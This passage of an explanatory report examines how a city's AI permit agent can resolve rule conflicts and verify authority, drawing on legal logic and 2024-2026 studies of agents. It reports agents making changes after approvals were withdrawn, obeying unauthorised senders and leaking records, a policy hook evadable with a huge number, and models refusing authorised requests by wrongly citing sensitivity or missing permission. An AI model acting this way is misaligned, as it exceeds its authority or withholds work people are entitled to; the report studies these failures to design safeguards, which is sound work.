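2. It collects every rule that supports the opposite conclusion. It finds R2.
3. For each opposing rule, it checks whether the rule's conditions are false or whether a stronger rule defeats it. R3 defeats R2, so the program concludes "do not issue".

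When the program tries to reach the conclusion "issue", it fails at step 3, because nothing defeats R3. If the payment had bounced, R2 would not apply and R3 would prevail without any ranking. If both rules applied and had no ranking, the program would reach neither conclusion.

The ranking itself may be in dispute. In the 1990s, Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor developed logics of legal argument in which a program handles disputes about priority in the same way as any other dispute. One argument puts R3 first because it is an ordinance, and another puts R2 first because it is newer. A further rule, that rank takes precedence over date, decides between these arguments, and the program then applies the result to the permit. For the two ordinances, no such rule decides between date and specificity. The program correctly reaches no conclusion about priority or the permit, because the law does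 not settle the question.

The maxims don't cover arguments that combine rules of different rank. Suppose a clerk's guideline classes any fair with gas burners as high-risk, and an ordinance bans permits for high-risk events until an inspector has visited. A department policy, which ranks between the two, requires staff to approve the fair now. The argument against approval ends with the strongest rule, the ordinance, but depends on the weakest, the guideline. If a program compares only the last rule in each argument, the ordinance overrides the policy and the fair has to wait. If it compares the weakest rule in each, the policy overrides the guideline and the fair goes ahead. Whoever builds the program has to choose a method, and a lawyer should check the choice, because the right outcome depends on whether the guideline interprets the ordinance correctly.

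### The order that developers teach to models

Language models also have an order of priority, but it ranks sources of instructions rather than laws. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy and trained a model to follow it. The system message, which usually comes from the operator, takes precedence over the user's messages, which take precedence over text that a tool returns, such as a web page. The hierarchy was partly meant to improve security, since many attacks work by getting a model to obey a lower-ranking instruction over a higher one. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this approach as dominant and note that OpenAI's Model Spec has five levels.

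This order can reverse the legal one. Suppose the Deputy puts R2 in the system message and the agent finds R3 by searching the city's database of ordinances. In law R3 outranks R2. In the instruction hierarchy, R2 has the rank of the operator and R3 arrives as tool output, at the bottom. A model that followed the hierarchy strictly would approve the fair on day 4. A capable model might treat the ordinance as a fact about the law rather than as an instruction, and warn the Deputy. But the hierarchy alone doesn't produce that result, so the office has to give the model the legal ranking as well. (It also doesn't establish whether the person giving an instruction had any authority to give it.)

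### Up to twelve levels

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether models can apply a ranking given in the prompt. They tagged each instruction with a number and told the model to follow as many instructions as possible. When instructions conflicted, the one with the lower number was to take priority, and if the numbers were equal, the one later in the prompt was. This resembles *lex superior* followed by *lex posterior*, with no counterpart to *lex specialis*. However, the order of rules in a prompt may not match the order in which they were adopted, since a prompt can list a 2021 ordinance after a 2024 policy. The test never used the tie-break, because conflicting instructions always had different numbers.

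The benchmark has 853 tasks. In 427 of them, a model writes a short program while following 12 style instructions with up to 12 levels of priority. One instruction might require two-space indents, another four-space indents and a third tabs. The other 426 tasks come from the work of 46 kinds of agent and have up to seven levels of priority. A model passes a task only if it satisfies every instruction that should prevail and, in the programming tasks, its program works.

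| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1% |

Gemini scored highest of the 13 models. The strict scoring makes the models look worse at ranking than they are, because a model must get every winning instruction right to pass a task. A programming task has six winning style instructions on average, and a model that got each one right 87% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 43% of such tasks. Some failures may also come from the benchmark, since the human check of its instructions and scoring implies a ceiling of roughly 80%.

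Still, the conflicts cause part of the difficulty. Zhang, Li and colleagues made three versions of the programming tasks with the same number of winning instructions. Accuracy was 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points lower, depending on the model, in the version with 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts than in the version with six levels and no conflicts. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the programming tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at the high reasoning setting.

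The most worrying result for an office is that small changes to the priority numbers in the tags affected whether models passed a task. The researchers kept the numbers in the same order, so the correct answer stayed the same, yet in five of the six models tested, at least 8% of tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. A program that sorts rules by rank would not be affected.

The models in this test date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A permit office also needs fewer levels, because statute, ordinance, policy and the applicant's request would cover most cases.

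### Position, role and label

A system message comes before the user's message, has a different technical role, and often reads like a policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied these features separately while keeping the wording of each instruction fixed. Agents running Claude Opus 5 wrote 1,080 scenarios, which the researchers reviewed. Each scenario contained instructions that no single reply could satisfy together, such as five ways of capitalising the same name. The researchers tested 14 freely downloadable models, most of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 26 model settings. They used a program to score almost 1.9 million replies.

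In one experiment, models received the operator's policy first, either as a real system message or as a user message with the same label and wording, and then a conflicting instruction from the user, a tool or a saved note. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, models followed the policy less often if it was a system message than if it was a user message. This was true in all 26 settings, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

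The system role itself may not have weakened the policy. The models' chat formats also put tool descriptions in the system message, so the policy's position relative to those descriptions differed between the two versions. When the task concerned only the format of an answer, with no tools to call, the drop appeared in none of the 26 settings. For gpt-oss, a pair of open models from OpenAI, the system role helped in those tasks. But an agent that issues permits calls tools and writes records, so its operator can't assume that the system message is the safest place for a rule.

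Training seems to matter a great deal. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank these sources, and its two models followed an opening policy over a later instruction in 63% and 76% of the replies that took a side. Alibaba's older Qwen 3 models did so in 6% to 17%. The families also differ in other ways, so Laddha and colleagues don't attribute the gap to training alone. *Diagnose, Localize, Align* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence from groups of cooperating agents built on small models. Retraining only the layers most involved in resolving conflicts raised accuracy on medical questions by 5.6 points in one set-up.

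The order of two instructions also affects which one a model follows, but not always in the same direction. When both were in one message, models followed the first in 72–95% of the replies that followed either one. When they were in separate messages, that share fell to 23–63%. He et al. found that models tended to follow the later of two contradictory requirements within an instruction. The studies used different models and tasks, so an office can't rely on putting the more important rule first, or last, to settle the conflict between R2 and R3.

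Stating the priority outright works better. Laddha and colleagues also numbered the instructions by priority, with one conflict per task. Among replies that followed either instruction, the largest Qwen 3.5 model followed the stated order 95% of the time with reasoning on and 76% with it off. A smaller Qwen 3.5 model reached 98.5%, but 87% when replies that followed neither instruction were counted as failures. These scores are much higher than on the 12-level test, which has many conflicts per task and stricter scoring. But no setting reliably kept two levels in order in 95% of all usable replies.

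### Choosing a winner or asking a person

A system that always chooses one of the conflicting rules is fast because nobody has to wait for a reply, but its mistakes are hard to notice. In the study by Laddha and colleagues, a keyword check found that at most 2.9% of the replies that chose between two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged. If the agent wrongly applies R2, the organiser receives a normal-looking permit and may book bands and stalls before anyone discovers that the permit is unlawful.

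Asking a person costs staff time and delay. Let $p$ be the chance that the automatic choice is wrong, $L$ the cost of a wrong choice and $c$ the cost of asking. If the person answers correctly, asking is worthwhile when

$$pL > c.$$

Suppose a question costs the city $20 and an unlawful permit costs $4,000 in refunds and legal work. Asking saves money on average whenever the chance of error is above 0.5%. If a model chose the right side 98.5% of the time, its 1.5% error rate would cost the city an average of $60 per case, so the city should ask. These dollar amounts are invented, and an office would have to estimate its own.

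Recording the answer saves money when the same conflict recurs. R2 and R3 conflict over every complete, paid application. With 1,000 applications a year, asking each time would cost $20,000, while asking once and recording the answer would cost $20. A program can then apply the recorded priority every time, without relying on a model to retain the ranking. The record should state which rule prevails and why. If it says "R3 prevails because it is an ordinance," a later reader will know to review the priority if the council repeals R3 or gives the department power to shorten the wait.

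When a new conflict arises, the agent needs a default to follow until someone decides which rule prevails, preferably one that can be reversed. For the street fair, the agent should hold the application. Missing the 5-day deadline breaks a department policy, but the city can still issue the permit on day 10. For a rent subsidy, a family could lose its home while the application is on hold, so a provisional payment might be the better default. Cedar's fixed preference for prohibitions would be a poor default in that case.

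Asking also fails if nobody answers, as happened when Merigoux reported the conflict in the French housing rules. For each kind of question, an office therefore needs a deadline and a named person entitled to settle it. The Deputy can confirm that an ordinance outranks a policy, because the law already provides the answer. For the conflict between the two ordinances, the Deputy can adopt a working interpretation, but a court may reject it, and only the council can remove the conflict by amending one of them. Relac describes a possible legal system in which a court that found an earlier and a later rule in conflict would have to ask the legislature to confirm the repeal of the earlier one. The legislature has the power to change the law, but the parties would have to wait for its answer.

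## How can a system check that a decision-maker has the power to decide?

Once the city knows that R3 outranks R2, it knows when it may issue the street fair permit, but not who may issue it. On day 10, the Director, the Deputy and the AI agent can each trigger an approval, and the permit system produces the same document whoever does. An authority check must determine which of these approvals is a decision of the city.

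### When an act counts as a decision

The philosopher John Searle described institutions as systems of rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". The rules of chess make a certain position of the pieces count as checkmate, and a state's law makes a registrar's declaration count as the creation of a marriage. In 1996 the logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot built a formal account of institutional power on this idea. Their logic has a connective for "counts as":

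$$A \Rightarrow_s B$$

This means that in the institution $s$, $A$ counts as $B$. To express a power, the formula also needs to name whoever acts. Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, write $E_i A$ for "agent $i$ brings it about that $A$", which gives

$$E_i A \Rightarrow_s E_i B.$$

For the Director, $A$ is a signed approval and $B$ is a permit, so when the Director signs an approval, this counts in the city as granting a permit. No such formula holds for the AI agent. Its approval produces a document but does not grant a permit under the city's rules. In *Constitutive Norms and Counts-as Conditionals*, Grossi and Jones quote the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin as saying that failing to comply with a rule of this kind leads to nullity, not to punishment.

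The logic also has an operator $D_s$, where $D_s B$ means roughly that the institution recognises $B$. A program can get from a signature to a recognised permit in three steps:

1. The Director signs, so $A$ is true. Since $A$ counts as something in the city, the city recognises the signature: $D_s A$.
2. The "counts as" rule is itself binding in the city: $D_s(A \rightarrow B)$.
3. From these two it follows that the city recognises the permit: $D_s B$.

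The conclusion is $D_s B$ rather than $B$ because the result holds only within the institution. If part of the fair were on state parkland, the parks agency might not recognise the city's permit.

Jones and Sergot also explain why influencing an official does not confer the official's power. Suppose an aide persuades the Director to sign a permit. The aide's success implies that the Director signs, so in ordinary logic anything that follows from the signature also follows from the aide's success. The aide would then seem to have the power to grant permits. They block this step by not letting extra conditions be added freely to the left side of a "counts as" rule. The Director's signature still counts, but only as the Director's act. The same applies to an AI agent whose recommendation persuades the Director.

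"Counts as" rules can have exceptions too. In an example from Governatori and Rotolo, raising one hand at an auction counts as a bid, but not if the person also scratches their head. Grossi and Jones discuss a wedding at which the couple threatens to kill the officer unless the officer marries them. A checker that finds a rule creating a power must therefore also look for exceptions to it. If the city barred officials from deciding on their own events, the Director's signature on a permit for the Director's own fair would not count.

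### Tracing the power to its source

These ideas lead to a procedure for authority matching:

1. Identify the type of decision and the facts on which its limits depend, such as the size of the event.
2. Find the rule that creates the power, and check that the person it names holds that office.
3. Trace the chain of delegation from that person to whoever made the decision.
4. At every link, check the limits of subject, amount and time, whether the giver was allowed to delegate, and whether the recipient can hold the power.
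5. Confirm that every grant was still in force when the decision was made.

Let $S_0$ be the set of decisions that the rule allows its first holder to make, and let $S_1, \ldots, S_n$ be the sets of decisions that the later delegations cover. A decision $d$ is within the power of the last person in the chain only if

$$d \in S_0 \cap S_1 \cap \cdots \cap S_n$$

and every delegation was allowed and in force. One bad link invalidates the decision. For the fair of 800 people, the result is:

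| Link | Within the limits? | Allowed and in force? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 to the Director | Yes, 800 is more than 500 | Yes, by ordinance | Holds |
| Director to Deputy | Yes, 800 is within 1,000 | Yes, R4 allows it and the Director signed it | Holds |
| Deputy to agent | No limits to check | No, R4 forbids further delegation | Fails |

For a fair of 1,200 people, the Deputy's link would also fail and the Director would have to decide. If the fair had only 400 people, R1 would not apply, and the system would have to find another rule in Step 2, because seniority alone does not give the Director the power to decide.

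Limits on amount are easy to evade if the city defines the decision badly. An organiser who expects 1,200 people could file two applications for 600 on neighbouring blocks, and each would be within the Deputy's limit. Step 1 therefore needs a rule for deciding when two applications concern the same event.

A checker also has to distinguish delegation from appointment. In *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, Jones, Artikis and Pitt describe officials who have the power to appoint people to roles that carry their own powers. Suppose the mayor appoints the Events Director but has no power to decide permits. The Director can still decide them because that power comes from the ordinance, not the mayor. A program that treated the appointment as a delegation would find that the mayor had no such power to delegate and wrongly reject every permit the Director signed.

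The procedure takes it as known who made the decision, which courts sometimes have to settle first.

### What a valid login proves

The access matrix, one of the oldest ways to control who may do what in computer security, is a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. A system can store the columns as access lists, kept with each resource, or the rows as capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that the holder presents with a request. In the permit system, the cell for the Deputy's account and the permit register contains "approve". The agent doesn't need a row of its own because it uses the Deputy's.

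Many organisations assign rights to roles instead of individuals. Jones and colleagues criticise a widely used model of role-based access control, from the US standards agency NIST, for being unclear about what a role is. The model describes a role both as a set of permissions and as a job with its own qualifications, authority and responsibility. In practice, a person can have the permissions without the authority. For example, if the Director cancels the delegation and nobody tells the IT department, the Deputy's account keeps the role "permit approver" after the Deputy has lost the power.

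In the early 1990s, Martín Abadi, Michael Burrows, Butler Lampson and Gordon Plotkin developed a logic for reasoning about such systems. Its central idea is that one party can "speak for" another. If $A$ speaks for $B$, then for every statement $p$,

$$(A \text{ says } p) \rightarrow (B \text{ says } p).$$

The permit system in effect reasons as follows:

1. A logged-in session says "approve this fair".
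2. The session used the Deputy's password, so it speaks for the Deputy. Therefore the Deputy says "approve this fair".
3. The access list gives the Deputy control over approvals, so the system approves the fair.

The reasoning is valid, but the second step treats everything the agent says as something the Deputy says, including approvals of files the Deputy has never opened. The logic can also express that one party is quoting another. If the agent had its own identity, the system could distinguish "the agent, quoting the Deputy" from the Deputy and use the access list to reject the agent's approvals.

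### Signed credentials for AI agents

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to give agents such an identity. They distinguish authentication, which confirms who someone is, from authorisation, which determines what that person or program may do. Their design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one service with an account from another or allow a calendar app to read their flight bookings. It uses three digital tokens:

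- **A user ID token**, from the service where the user logs in, identifies the person.
- **An agent ID token** identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits.
- **A delegation token**, which the user signs, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the user has revoked it.

A service that receives a request from the agent can verify all three before it acts. In the street fair case, the log would then show that an agent had acted for the Deputy, not just the Deputy's name.

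South and colleagues don't want to rely on a prompt to keep an agent within its limits, because a model can misread its instructions or an attacker can override them. They suggest that a language model translate the user's instructions into formal access rules, which the user reviews and ordinary software enforces. They consider limits on resources, such as files and databases, more reliable than limits on tasks. But a permit office needs both, because write access to the permit register could let an agent approve a fair as well as correct an address.

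Longer chains of delegation are harder to verify. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey, explains that OAuth 2.0 assumes a single delegation from a person to one client, with the person present to consent. If OAuth is used unchanged, an agent either reuses the person's token or holds a key with very broad access. The survey found no widely deployed token that carries a verifiable chain of delegations. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, would require services to validate the whole chain and ensure that no recipient gets more permissions than the delegator had. It also recommends time limits and lets a policy cap the length of the chain. A cap of one delegation would express R4's ban on further delegation by the Deputy.

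Each of these mechanisms proves something different:

| Mechanism | What a successful check proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Access list | The account has this right in the system | That whoever is using the account has the power |
| Capability | The request comes with a genuine token | That the holder was entitled to receive it |
| "Speaks for" logic | The request follows from the system's statements about who speaks for whom | That those statements match the law |
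| Signed delegation | This user gave this agent this permission | That the user was allowed to delegate |

If the Deputy signed a delegation token for the agent, every signature would be genuine, but the agent would still have no power to grant permits. The software can detect this only if somebody has also encoded R4.

### The policy decision point

A policy decision point is a service that compares a proposed action with written policy before the action takes effect. In *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026), it returns "allow", "deny" or "require approval", and separate software, the enforcement point, carries out the result. The policy decision point is a suitable place for the authority check because it can consult the delegation register instead of trusting what the agent reports about itself.

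Shaw built such a service, called Oathpost. Its rules can limit delegation to one step and require every delegated action to name the grant that authorises it (Shaw, 2026, *One Policy, Four Interception Points*). In the street fair case, a service with a similar rule would look for a grant to the agent, find none and send the application to the Deputy.

The outcome can be wrong even if the system correctly judges whether a decision-maker has authority. The approval may lapse before the action takes effect, the record of the decision may disappear, or a request may take a route that bypasses the policy. Researchers studied all of these faults in 2026.

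### Approvals that go out of date

An agent may read an approval, prepare a request and then act after somebody has withdrawn the approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories, all since fixed, about approvals in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments it had not shown the user. In the other five, the approval still applied after a relevant change. For example, OpenClaw would run a script that a user had approved even if somebody had since rewritten it.

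To see how models react to such changes, Santos-Grueiro gave five of them 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a record. The prompt stated that the model could make the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Midway through the task, the software withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The model received no signal, a notice, or access to a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often each model completed the task without authority:

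| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's service refused many of them as possible cybersecurity misuse.)

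The first column overstates the models' carelessness, because their ordinary tools could have revealed only 14 of the 36 changes. Even so, GPT went ahead in 8 of those 14 cases and Sonnet in 9. The status tool helped mainly when a model used it, and GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in only 12.

Tests of agents can miss unauthorised actions. Santos-Grueiro added an approval step to three tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and withdrew the approval just before the agent made its change. Four of the five models made the unauthorised change every time, and the benchmark's own scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

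A notice can't solve the problem completely, because somebody may withdraw an approval after the agent's last look at it. Santos-Grueiro therefore puts the check in the service that makes the change, in the same indivisible operation as the change itself. The service requires one complete justification $J$ for exactly this action, with a live approval, up-to-date facts and every other condition $k$ that the policy sets:

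$$\exists J \;\forall k:\; J \text{ satisfies condition } k$$

A single justification must satisfy every condition, which is stricter than requiring each condition to have some justification that satisfies it ($\forall k\,\exists J$). Suppose the Director approves the street fair and the organiser then adds fireworks. The Director approves the new version but withdraws that approval when the fire chief objects, and nobody cancels the original approval. A program that checked each condition separately would find a live approval (the original) and an approval that matches the current application (the withdrawn one), and would issue a permit for the fireworks. The stricter check would refuse the permit because no single approval is both live and up to date.

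In a test with two coding tasks, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published software in all 12 attempts after the release owner had silently withdrawn permission. When the system checked the approval, none of the attempts went through, and in 11 of 12 runs the agents published to a separate test site instead, as their instructions allowed. The check added less than a millisecond on average to a process of about 50 milliseconds. These results show that the mechanism enforces the policy it receives, but not how often approvals lapse in practice, since Santos-Grueiro created the changes on purpose and 13 of the 17 advisories concern one product.

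When approvals and permits are on separate services, the approval service issues a single-use reservation for one action, which expires quickly. The permit service uses up the reservation when it makes the change. If the Director withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the permit service can still issue the permit until the reservation expires. This gap can be very short, because on cloud servers over 95% of actions on separate records finished within a limit of 100 milliseconds, and almost all finished within 300.

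An office also has to distinguish a withdrawn approval from a delegation that has ended. If the Deputy approves the fair on Monday and the Director ends the delegation on Tuesday, Monday's decision normally remains valid. A program that required the delegation to still be in force on Wednesday, when the system is due to issue the permit, would block a lawful decision. The program should check that the delegation was in force when the Deputy made the decision, and that nobody has withdrawn the approval by the time the system issues the permit.

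### Records that lose their last entries

An auditor can trace a chain of authority only if the record of the decision exists. Many systems protect their records with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short code, or hash, computed from that entry and the hash before it:

$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1} \,\Vert\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry and $\Vert$ joins two pieces of text. If somebody alters an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. But if the newest entries disappear, the remaining chain still passes every check.

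To prevent such losses, Oathpost saves each decision to the database before it answers. If it can't save the decision, it returns an error instead of the decision. Shaw tested this with 13 kinds of fault, including database crashes, network failures and full disks. Each test sent 30 requests a second for 75 seconds, and the fault usually lasted from the 20th second to the 40th. A separate program recorded every request and answer and compared its record with the chain.

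In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, every decision that a client had received appeared exactly once in the chain. To check that the comparison could detect a loss, Shaw also ran a weaker version, which let the database confirm an entry before writing it to disk. Database crashes then erased seven decisions over five runs, at least one in each, but every chain still passed its integrity check.

The record lists only decisions, so an auditor who finds "allow" in the chain can't assume that the action took place. In the main runs, 287 requests received no answer although the chain contained a decision, and another 4,548 answers came after the client's two-second deadline. To check this for a permit, the office would have to compare the decision with the permit register.

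Saving first also limits speed. One organisation could make about 58 decisions a second on Shaw's laptop before delays became too long. That is far more than a permit office needs, but it could be too slow for a company with thousands of busy agents.

The default setting is a more serious risk for an office. If Oathpost gives no answer, the client software lets the action run and records the missing answer, unless somebody has chosen the stricter setting, which blocks the action. Shaw's guarantee that nothing runs without a recorded "allow" applies only to the stricter setting.

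### One policy in four places

An organisation can intercept an agent's actions inside the agent's code, at a gateway in front of its tools, on its network connection, or through a hook that a coding agent runs before each action. Staff will expect the same policy to give the same answer on all four routes. Shaw tested whether it does by sending Oathpost's existing test cases and 1,360 generated ones through each route. Each full run compared the other three routes with the first in 1,865 cases that they could carry, and the decisions, reasons and records all matched.

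The generated cases also exposed a defect in the hook, which could not process whole numbers of $2^{53}$ (about nine quadrillion) or more. One policy allowed a search tool to return at most 100 results. Three routes passed a request for $10^{30}$ results to the policy decision point, which refused it, but the hook did not pass the request on. Under the strict setting, the hook blocked the action without recording a decision. Under the default setting, it did not stop the action and only added one to a count of gaps, so an agent could escape the policy by writing a very large number.

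Some routes also carried too little information to apply every rule. Of 1,540 cases that the decision point could evaluate, the network route could not carry 367 and the hook could not carry 1,188. Most of the hook's gap came from how Shaw set up the tests rather than from the hook itself. An office should still check which facts reach the decision point on each route, because no rule can enforce the Deputy's limit of 1,000 if the size of the event doesn't arrive.

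Comparing only the decisions can miss arguments left out of a request. When Shaw deliberately removed arguments from requests, the decision stayed the same in 97 of 217 cases, and only a comparison of the recorded requests revealed the problem. For example, a fair of 800 people would get the same decision whether or not the request included its size, and the fault would surface only when somebody applied to hold a fair for 1,200. Shaw tested only Oathpost, so other products may do better or worse.

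### Mapping who can bring about what

All these checks assume that the office knows every route to a decision. To find these routes, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, list the outcomes that matter and ask which people and models can bring about each one. In their paper, "authority" means what the system lets somebody do, which is closer to ability than to legal power.

The method looks for the smallest groups that can produce an outcome, meaning groups that would fail if any member dropped out. In a banking example, a case handler wants to compensate a client. If the handler has no access to payments, no group can do it. If the handler has full access, the handler can do it alone. If the handler can only request payments and a reviewer can only approve them, the smallest group is both of them.

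Chen and colleagues applied this to 13 configurations of three coding agents, using 599 outcomes such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords. The names of the settings were a poor guide to what they did:

| Product and setting | Outcomes possible | Outcomes that need more than one participant |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks for approval | 597 | 279 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 0 |
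| OpenCode, build | 537 | 0 |
| OpenCode, plan | 537 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 473 |
| Gemini CLI, "yolo" | 552 | 7 |
| Gemini CLI, plan | 76 | 7 |

Full access in Codex barely increased what the system could do. It mainly removed the second participant, which raised the share of outcomes the model could produce alone from 53% to 100%. OpenCode's plan setting stops the main agent from editing files in the usual way, but the agent can still change them through the command line or pass the work to another agent. Gemini's plan setting leaves few outcomes possible because it removes the command line.

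Chen and colleagues also score each participant. For every outcome, a participant gets 1 divided by the size of the smallest group that needs them, or 0 if no group does, and the score is the average over all outcomes. When Codex asks for approval, its model can produce 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so it scores

$$\frac{318 + 279/2}{599} \approx 0.764.$$

A helper agent that Codex starts has the same score. It adds a participant that can act but does not add a check. In a different Codex setting, a second model reviews requests in place of the user. The number of participants stays at two, but a legal power depends on who they are. The number also does not show whether a model can judge who is entitled to order an action.

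A city could use the same method to compare what its software allows with what its rules allow. For a fair of 800 people, the rules let the Director or the Deputy issue the permit. The software also lets the agent issue it alone, and may let a database administrator do so by editing the register. The city should close these extra routes. If the agent could only prepare applications for the Deputy to approve, it would no longer appear on the map, because the Deputy could issue the permit without it. The map would look the same even if the Deputy approved every application unread, a habit that South and colleagues warn can develop when people receive too many approval requests.

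## Can AI agents tell who is entitled to order an action?

Suppose the city takes decisions on street fairs away from its AI agent. The Director now decides each application and tells the agent which permits to issue. R4 is no longer an obstacle, because the agent only carries out the Director's decisions. But clerks, organisers and other agents can also send it messages. The agent is able to issue a permit that the Director hasn't approved, so something has to stop it from doing so when a clerk asks.

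### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when it has wide powers and uses them for someone who lacks them. (The deputy in this phrase is the program. In the street fair case that means the agent, not the official called the Deputy.)

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to change the file, even though the customer did not.

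Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the customer's, with no way to specify which it was using. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy argues for capabilities instead. Customers would give the compiler an access token that also identifies the output file, so a customer without a token for the billing file could not have directed output there.

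An AI agent can be in the compiler's position. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which an agent that lacks a permission makes a request to one that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. The paper notes that developers generally don't train models to question a user's authority. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people gave orders to deployed agents they did not own. The agents complied with most of these requests, including one that led an agent to disclose 124 email records, and refused only those that looked overtly suspicious. Refusing only such requests would work poorly in a permit office, because a clerk's request to issue a permit looks just like the Director's.

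### What a model knows about the sender

A model can judge a request only from the information it receives. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined four programs that connect language models to chat channels and tools: OpenClaw, NemoClaw, SecLawAI and IronClaw. None of them gives the model a stable identifier for the sender or a list of what the sender may do. IronClaw keeps an identifier internally but drops it before the text reaches the model. SecLawAI passes on an unverified first name, which two people may share.

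This is a deliberate choice in OpenClaw, since its security policy assumes a personal assistant with one trusted operator. That may suit one person's laptop, but not an office where a Director, a Deputy and several clerks share an agent. The instruction hierarchy ranks the channels through which instructions arrive, not the people who send them, so it doesn't solve this problem.

### One request with two right answers

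SudoBench, the test that Siu and colleagues published in November 2026, measures how well models judge authority with and without this information. It has 135 pairs of scenarios, set in an invented consulting firm with six staff. The two halves of a pair share the same request, documents and tools. Only one field, which the surrounding software supplies, is different, and it makes the request authorised in one half and unauthorised in the other. There are 45 pairs of each kind:

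- **Different user.** A user asks for something that needs a permission, such as access to personnel files. In one half the user has the permission, and in the other the user doesn't.
- **Different author.** A user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a memo. In one half a verified colleague wrote it, and in the other an outsider or unverified person did.
- **Different permissions, same author.** A verified colleague's memo asks for an action, but the session's permissions allow that action in only one half.

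A model passes a pair only if it acts in the authorised half and declines in the other. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the model carries out the authorised request in pair $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $d_i$ be 1 if it declines the unauthorised one and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

$$\frac{1}{135}\sum_{i=1}^{135} a_i\, d_i.$$

A model that always acts has every $d_i$ equal to 0, and one that always refuses has every $a_i$ equal to 0. Both score zero, although each gives the right answer in half of the scenarios.

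Siu and colleagues tested ten models and averaged the results:

| What the model received | Pairs passed | Authorised requests completed | Unauthorised requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authorisation information | 5.8% | 61.0% | 40.1% |
| Labels naming each document's author | 20.1% | 63.2% | 54.4% |
| A list of permissions | 45.9% | 61.0% | 83.3% |
| Both | 49.3% | 62.9% | 85.6% |
| Both, plus an outside check that blocks every unauthorised call | 62.9% | 62.9% | 100% |

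Without authorisation information, the model receives the same input for both halves of a pair. It can pass only by answering them differently, so the 5.8% pass rate reflects chance variation. The models acted in both halves of 55% of the pairs and in neither half of 34%.

Each kind of information helped most on the pairs where it determined the answer. The author labels raised the pass rate on the "different author" pairs from 6.2% to 49.6%, and the list of permissions raised it to 50–52% on the other two kinds of pair. Nearly all of the improvement came from the models declining more unauthorised requests. They completed only 61–63% of the authorised ones, whatever information they had.

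### Why an outside check can't repair a refusal

Siu and colleagues calculated the effect of the outside check in the last row by taking the runs in which models had both kinds of information and counting every unauthorised call as blocked, which is the best any such check could do. The pairs in which a model had acted in both halves, 13.6% of the total, then passed. The remaining failures, 37% of all pairs, still failed because the model never made the authorised call, and a check that blocks calls can't add a missing one.

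Suppose an office receives 950 authorised requests and 50 unauthorised ones, and its agent performs at these average rates. With both kinds of information, the agent would carry out about 7 of the unauthorised requests and fail to carry out about 350 of the authorised ones. A perfect outside check would block all the unauthorised requests, but staff would still have to deal with the 350 authorised ones.

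To find out why models failed on authorised requests, Siu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 classify 500 of the failures. The most common stated reason, in 22% of them, was that the material was sensitive, as in "this is HR data". In these cases, the model based its decision on the type of file, even though the user or the memo's author had the authority to ask for it. In another 12%, the model wrongly claimed that an authorisation was missing. A third of the failures had other causes, such as confusion about the task, and the last third were unclear, partly because the classifier saw only the first 200 to 250 characters of each reply.

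Giving models a list of permissions changed the reasons they gave for failing more than how often they failed. When models had only the author labels, they cited sensitivity in 27% of failures and a missing authorisation in 4%. When they also had the list, the figures were 18% and 15%, because some models misread the list. Some failures were not refusals. When models had both the labels and the list, 15% of the failures on authorised requests occurred because the run reached its five-turn limit, and excluding these raises the completion rate to 66.7%.

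An outside check also changes which model is best:

| Model | Pairs passed with both kinds of information | With the outside check as well |
|---|---|---|
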